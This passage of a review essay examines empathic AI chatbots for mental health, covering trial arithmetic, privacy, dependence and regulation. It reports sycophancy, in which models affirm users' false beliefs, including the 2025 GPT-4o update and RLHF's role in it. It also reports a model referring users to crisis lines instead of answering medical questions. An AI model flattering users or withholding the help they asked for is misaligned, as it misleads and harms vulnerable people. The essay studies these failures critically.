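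Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, varied a chatbot's voice instead of its words. For four weeks, 981 people used a version that replied in text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. Loneliness at first seemed lower among voice users than among text users, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. An engaging voice may sound more caring, but the study did not test empathy. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy users may have differed from light users from the start.

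Users may do better with something else even when an agent seems empathic. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had 52 people in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five days and write a journal for another five, in random order. They rated AI as more empathic after chatting, but reported higher self-esteem after journaling. Like the self-help book for drinkers, a journal has no empathy. The experiment compared two activities rather than two versions of an agent, so it can't show whether a less friendly ChatGPT would have done any worse.

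### How large an effect should we expect?

Most of these trials found no significant effect on outcomes. That would be likely even if the chain from empathy to recovery were real, because multiplying the effects of its links gives a small overall effect. We can now replace the invented 0.5 for each link with more realistic figures.

Suppose that a trial gives half its users an empathic agent and half a neutral one, and that the version correlates at 0.35 with how empathic users find the agent. This is a little more than He and colleagues achieved with the confrontational Roby, where the difference of 0.64 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. Suppose also that perceived empathy has an effect of 0.28 on outcome, the same size as its correlation with outcome in human therapy. The correlation between version and outcome is then:

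0.35 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10

With two equal groups, a small correlation corresponds to a difference of about twice that number of standard deviations, so a correlation of about 0.1 would mean the groups differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the empathic agent would have the better outcome about 56% of the time.

The 0.2 figure is optimistic because it depends on all of the 0.28 being causal and carrying over from therapists to software. But it includes only the benefit that comes through perceived empathy. If Li and colleagues are right that empathy can also help when people don't notice it, the total effect would be larger.

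The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the difference it is looking for. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the convention of accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392, or about 390 people in each group. The number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller:

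| Difference in standard deviations | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | Perceived empathy of the motivational and confrontational Roby | about 40 |
| 0.20 | Outcome in the worked example | about 390 |
| 0.12 | Intention to quit after talking to the two Robys | about 1,100 |
| 0.11 | Health behaviour with a chatbot and without one | about 1,300 |

The last row comes from *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults. It found that chatbots improved health behaviours such as exercise by 0.11 standard deviations. That benefit comes from the whole chatbot, including its reminders, advice and exercises. Empathy would probably account for only part of it, so 0.2 looks too optimistic for an exercise coach. Chatbots have reduced depression by more than 0.11 standard deviations in trials, so empathy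 could have a larger effect in therapy.

The second experiment with Roby had about 115 people in each group, far more than needed to detect the difference in perceived empathy but too few to detect a difference of 0.12 in intention. The multiplication gives a predicted difference in intention of about 0.17, reasonably close to the observed 0.12, but with so few people the true difference could be between about −0.14 and 0.38.

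The results of Kirk and colleagues fit less well. If ratings of feeling understood have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is a guess, the warm versions raised them by about 0.4 standard deviations. By the same arithmetic, using the human figure of 0.28, emotional health should have improved by about 0.11, but the trial's interval excludes anything above 0.05. So in ordinary conversation, feeling understood by an agent seems to help people less than the human figure would suggest.

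Researchers need fewer people if they measure symptoms before the trial and adjust for them, or if each person tries every version, as in Li's study. Drop-out increases the number they must recruit. If only 13 of every 33 people provided usable data, as in that study, a trial that needs 390 people per group would have to recruit about 1,000 per group. Trials should also count the people who leave, because empathy's main effect may be to keep people from leaving.

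These numbers are large for a university laboratory but small for a company with a popular app. Woebot's makers had questionnaires from 36,070 users about their bond with it. They could have tested the difference in the worked example by randomly giving 390 of those users a version without the sympathetic phrases and comparing their symptoms two months later with those of 390 others.

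## When perceived empathy works against the user

A trial of that kind could also find that users of the sympathetic version did worse. Someone who feels understood may trust bad advice, reveal things she would rather have kept private, or spend her evenings with the agent instead of with friends. She would still rate the agent highly and use it often, so a company that tracked only ratings and engagement would miss the harm.

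### Agreeing with the user

If Hanna writes that walks are pointless, the agent can easily make her feel understood by telling her she is right. An empathic reply would recognise that she is discouraged without agreeing that walks are pointless. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system affirms what users believe or want to hear, whether or not it is true.

Language models are prone to sycophancy partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, and training makes the kinds of reply that score highly more likely. The scores often come from a second model, which developers have trained on people's choices between replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to choose replies that accept their premises, the second model learns to score agreement highly, and the first model then learns to agree more, even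 with false premises.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

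The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. OpenAI did not ask anyone about empathy, but the case is still a problem for the idea that an agent succeeds when its users respond well to it, because users' approval helped to produce the worse model and then to get it released.

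*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined how a model's agreement can harm the user. Participants got advice about a conflict with another person from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted the model more, rated its replies as better and thought they were more likely to return to it. The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why its users were less willing to make up. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the study has since appeared in *Science*, with three experiments on 2,405 people. It measured people's intentions, so it doesn't show how many of the conflicts lasted. But it shows that a model can make users more willing to return while working against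 their interests.

### Does a warm tone make a model less accurate?

A model could in principle be kind without agreeing. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this holds in practice. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer tone without changing the content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

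The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than this average.) On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
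|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief together with an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors in the warm models. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

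Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They point out that the earlier experiment lacked a control in which the model trains on the same conversations with the tone left alone. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added this plain control. The table shows how much accuracy each of their three models lost on three tests that both teams used, in percentage points:

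| Test | Llama: plain | Llama: warm | Qwen: plain | Qwen: warm | DeepSeek: plain | DeepSeek: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Medical knowledge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Plain training lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the nine comparisons, and warm training lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the training data caused most of the loss, because long chats prepare a model badly for short factual questions.

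The two results are compatible if model size matters. Shi's models were all small, with about eight billion parameters, and small models easily lose old abilities when they learn something new. Ibrahim and colleagues saw this too, as only their smallest model lost general knowledge on a standard exam. They ran their cold control only on much larger models, where training on the same chats did little harm by itself. Running the plain control on those larger models would show whether warmth itself does damage there.

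Shi's experiment gives little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy, because before any extra training the three models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time on the sycophancy test, which left little room for warmth to make them worse. Shi also compared a uniformly warm tone with one that varied by topic, using a smaller dataset whose topics matched the tests. The warm models lost little accuracy, but all three became 9 to 23 points less honest under pressure and ended up less honest than the models whose tone varied.

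The effect of a friendly personality varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 openly available models agreeable and disagreeable characters to play. Agreeable characters made some of the models more sycophantic, but had no effect on others or made them less sycophantic.

### Therapy that disagrees

Hanna is sad when she says that walks are pointless, and behavioural therapy has to question beliefs like this. Warm models did especially badly when users were sad or expressed wrong beliefs. But the experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody can look up whether a walk will help Hanna. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

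If the agent endorsed Hanna's belief, she would skip the walk meant to test it, and a lecture on the evidence for exercise might drive her away. A better reply acknowledges how she feels while disagreeing with her: "It sounds as if this week has left you doubting that anything helps. We can't tell yet whether the walks help, because you haven't been on one. Would you try ten minutes on Friday, and note your mood before and after?"

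*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that measures avoiding sycophancy and acknowledging the user's feelings as two separate skills. A language model plays a user who sends five messages, reacts to the replies and keeps pressing for the answer she wants. Another model then scores the conversation on each skill. In one example, a team lead is angry about a missed deadline and wants to accuse a colleague of causing it on purpose. The agent should recognise the frustration and say that a late report doesn't prove intent. If the user then produces a message in which the colleague admits it, the agent should change its mind. In general, refusing to change position when given new evidence also counts as sycophancy if the agent's position favours the user.

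Earlier tests sometimes counted any sympathy as sycophancy, so a developer could improve a model's score by making it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models and found that, under sustained pressure, they often gave in to the user but were seldom cold. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made them give in less, but it also made most of them colder. A language model did the scoring, and its ratings of coldness may differ from a person's.

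Training may work better than instructions. Shi and colleagues used training examples with a firm tone for sycophancy, a professional tone for medicine and a warm tone for emotional support. After this training, the Llama model resisted the user's opinion 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%, but still agreed about nine times in ten. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. The therapist whose client complained about his "damned silly" diary would be a good example, as he neither agreed that the diary was useless nor argued for it.

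### Telling the agent more

Therapy with an agent requires the user to disclose things she would tell few people. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans about this. All had used a chatbot for therapy or companionship and had at some point found one empathic. They described empathy as having five parts: understanding someone, feeling what they feel, caring about them, expressing all this, and helping.

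Most participants thought a chatbot could not share feelings or care, but they thought it could understand, express empathy and help. They counted being challenged when they were wrong as help. Almost all said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathic, and some had shared very sensitive things about grief, trauma and their relationships. One had talked at length about her father's death with a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations.

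Users can confide in a program without mistaking it for a person. Its lack of feelings even helped some users. One participant found it easier to say something embarrassing to "a computer program" than to a human being, but another said she wouldn't discuss her trauma with a chatbot that seemed too robotic. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine can therefore make people more or less open, depending on whether they fear judgement or want company.

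Hanna can benefit from telling the agent more. If she admits that she has been drinking in the evenings, the agent can plan around it. A therapist would also want to know, but has a legal duty to keep her secret. In a health advisory, the American Psychological Association (2025) points out that wellness apps are not subject to health care privacy laws. One interview participant also compared the agent with health professionals and wondered who sees what he types.

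Empathy can also make people less careful about their privacy. One participant thought an empathic chatbot leads users to let their guard down and give away identifying details without noticing. A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their data especially well, though a kind tone is no evidence of that. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy, and a few avoided voice conversations because they found it easy to say too much aloud.

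Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had found a chatbot empathic and relied on their memories, so the interviews can't show how much more anyone disclosed because of the empathy. The study does cite experiments by Lee and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. The people Cao and colleagues interviewed wanted passwords for sensitive conversations, automatic deletion, and outside checks that companies delete what they promise to delete. These measures would reduce the privacy risk without making the agent less empathic.

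### Coming back too often

Hanna's treatment will have worked when she goes for walks without the agent, but a company that earns money from daily use would prefer her to keep chatting. Users don't always prefer what is good for them either, as the experiments on sycophantic advice show.

Fang and colleagues, the MIT and OpenAI researchers who gave 981 people a chatbot with or without a voice for four weeks, also measured emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people, depended more on the chatbot and were more likely to use it in ways that caused them problems. This is only a correlation, and lonely people may simply use a chatbot more.

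The researchers randomly assigned the subject of the conversations. People assigned to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about whatever they liked, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. Among heavy users, dependence was more closely associated with impersonal conversations. Emotional conversation therefore doesn't seem to be the main source of dependence.

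The later trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to testing empathy because it randomly assigned how warm the agent was. It found no difference in emotional health. But it also fixed how much people chatted, and dependence is most worrying when someone can't stop. To test for this kind of dependence, researchers would have to let people use warm and cold agents as much as they wanted and see whether the warm ones crowd out other things in their lives.

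Dependence may also come from an agent's constant availability, which is why one participant in the Swedish trial wanted a daily limit. A human therapist ends the session after an hour, and her client has a week to practise before the next one. An agent could similarly close the conversation once Hanna has picked a time for her walk, and wait until Friday to ask how it went.

### Empathy at the wrong moment

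Li, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Government Chatbot Empathy*, showed 148 people in China a chat in which a citizen asks a government chatbot how to renew an identity card. In one version the chatbot gave only instructions. In the other it used emoticons and said it completely understood the citizen's situation. People who read the empathic version rated their willingness to keep using such a chatbot at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.3 for the plain version. The empathic chatbot also offered more guidance, which may explain part of the difference.

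In a second experiment with 120 people, half imagined having only five minutes to complete the renewal, and the other half imagined managing their own time. The empathic chatbot made the conversation feel more engaging and more like talking to a real person, but only for people without the deadline.

The data don't show that empathy puts people off under a deadline, although the researchers warn that it may and call it a double-edged sword. With the deadline, the effect of empathy on engagement was close to zero and could have been slightly positive or negative. The researchers also report that empathy no longer made the chatbot's information seem richer under the deadline, but the estimated effect was nearly the same with the deadline (0.69) as without it (0.80). It was no longer statistically significant because the margin of error was about six times as wide. Participants were also imagining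 their hurry while they read someone else's chat. A cautious reading is that sympathy stops helping when people are in a rush.

Most of Cao's participants likewise said they wanted empathy in personal conversations but not when looking up facts or getting work done. Some felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration. One had turned to a chatbot after his father died, and didn't want the sympathy to resurface when he later asked for something quick. Remembering what a user has said usually makes an agent seem more empathic, but here it brought up a painful subject at the wrong time.

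Misplaced sympathy can also replace the help someone asked for. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. Sometimes the model referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. Someone frightened about a symptom needs the medical answer at least as much as a calm person does. The original DeepSeek model lost only six percentage points, so this weakness varies between models.

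The risk is smaller for a therapy agent, because its users expect to talk about feelings. But if Hanna opens the app on her way out to check whether she agreed on ten minutes or twenty, she needs the agent to tell her which it was.

### How common is the harm?

Defenders of empathic agents can point out that we know little about how often these agents hurt people. In an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others narrowed 3,137 papers on the mental health harms of language model chatbots to 119 and found 22 types of harm. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), they concluded that the conceptual work on these harms remains speculative. It is unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users.

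The known cases can't show how common this harm is. *Generative AI and mental health* (ICT&health, 2026) describes a study of 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises, which found that reporters concentrated on the most severe outcomes. The case of the Belgian man whose chatbot encouraged his worst thoughts shows that such harm is possible, but newspapers don't report on users who came to no harm.

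Laboratory tests have a different limitation, which is that they don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Cao and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4o affirmed statements suggestive of psychosis 68% of the time. That rate is alarming in a model that millions of people used, but it describes replies to prepared messages of a kind most users never write. Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately made their scenarios difficult. They wrote two for each situation and usually kept the one that another model had failed, so their failure rates are higher than those in ordinary conversations.

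Experts on the National Academy of Medicine panel *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought that chatbots are probably harming people to an extent that nobody can measure. Trials could measure some of this harm if researchers recorded who got worse as well as the average improvement. Average scores can hide a small group of people for whom the agent reinforced beliefs that kept them ill.

### What designers and regulators require

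US law regulates an app according to what its maker claims it does. An app that claims to treat depression needs authorisation as a medical device, a requirement that contributed to Woebot's closure. The American Psychological Association notes in its advisory that no one regulates the safety or efficacy of wellness apps, which are meant to promote a healthy lifestyle and general wellbeing. It adds that there is little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release for products such as ChatGPT and Character AI, which people nonetheless use for therapy.

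Some states passed their own rules in 2025. Utah's law requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and restricts the sale of what users type. California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Illinois went furthest by forbidding therapists to let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, so an agent like Hanna's could not be part of a licensed therapist's treatment there.

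The rules in Utah and California address privacy, labelling and emergencies, so an agent could obey them and still tell Hanna that she is right about the walks. Preventing sycophancy is mostly left to the developers. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it, and after withdrawing the update, the company promised to test for it before each release. It also said it would block a release over problems with personality or honesty, even when users like the new version.

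Less is known about the safeguards in dedicated therapy agents. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safeguards in therapy agents that generate their own replies, and write that it is still poorly understood how developers put safety into practice. A crisis hotline message is easy to build and check, but a therapist has to read the conversations, including those that users rated highly, to judge whether an agent challenges its users enough.
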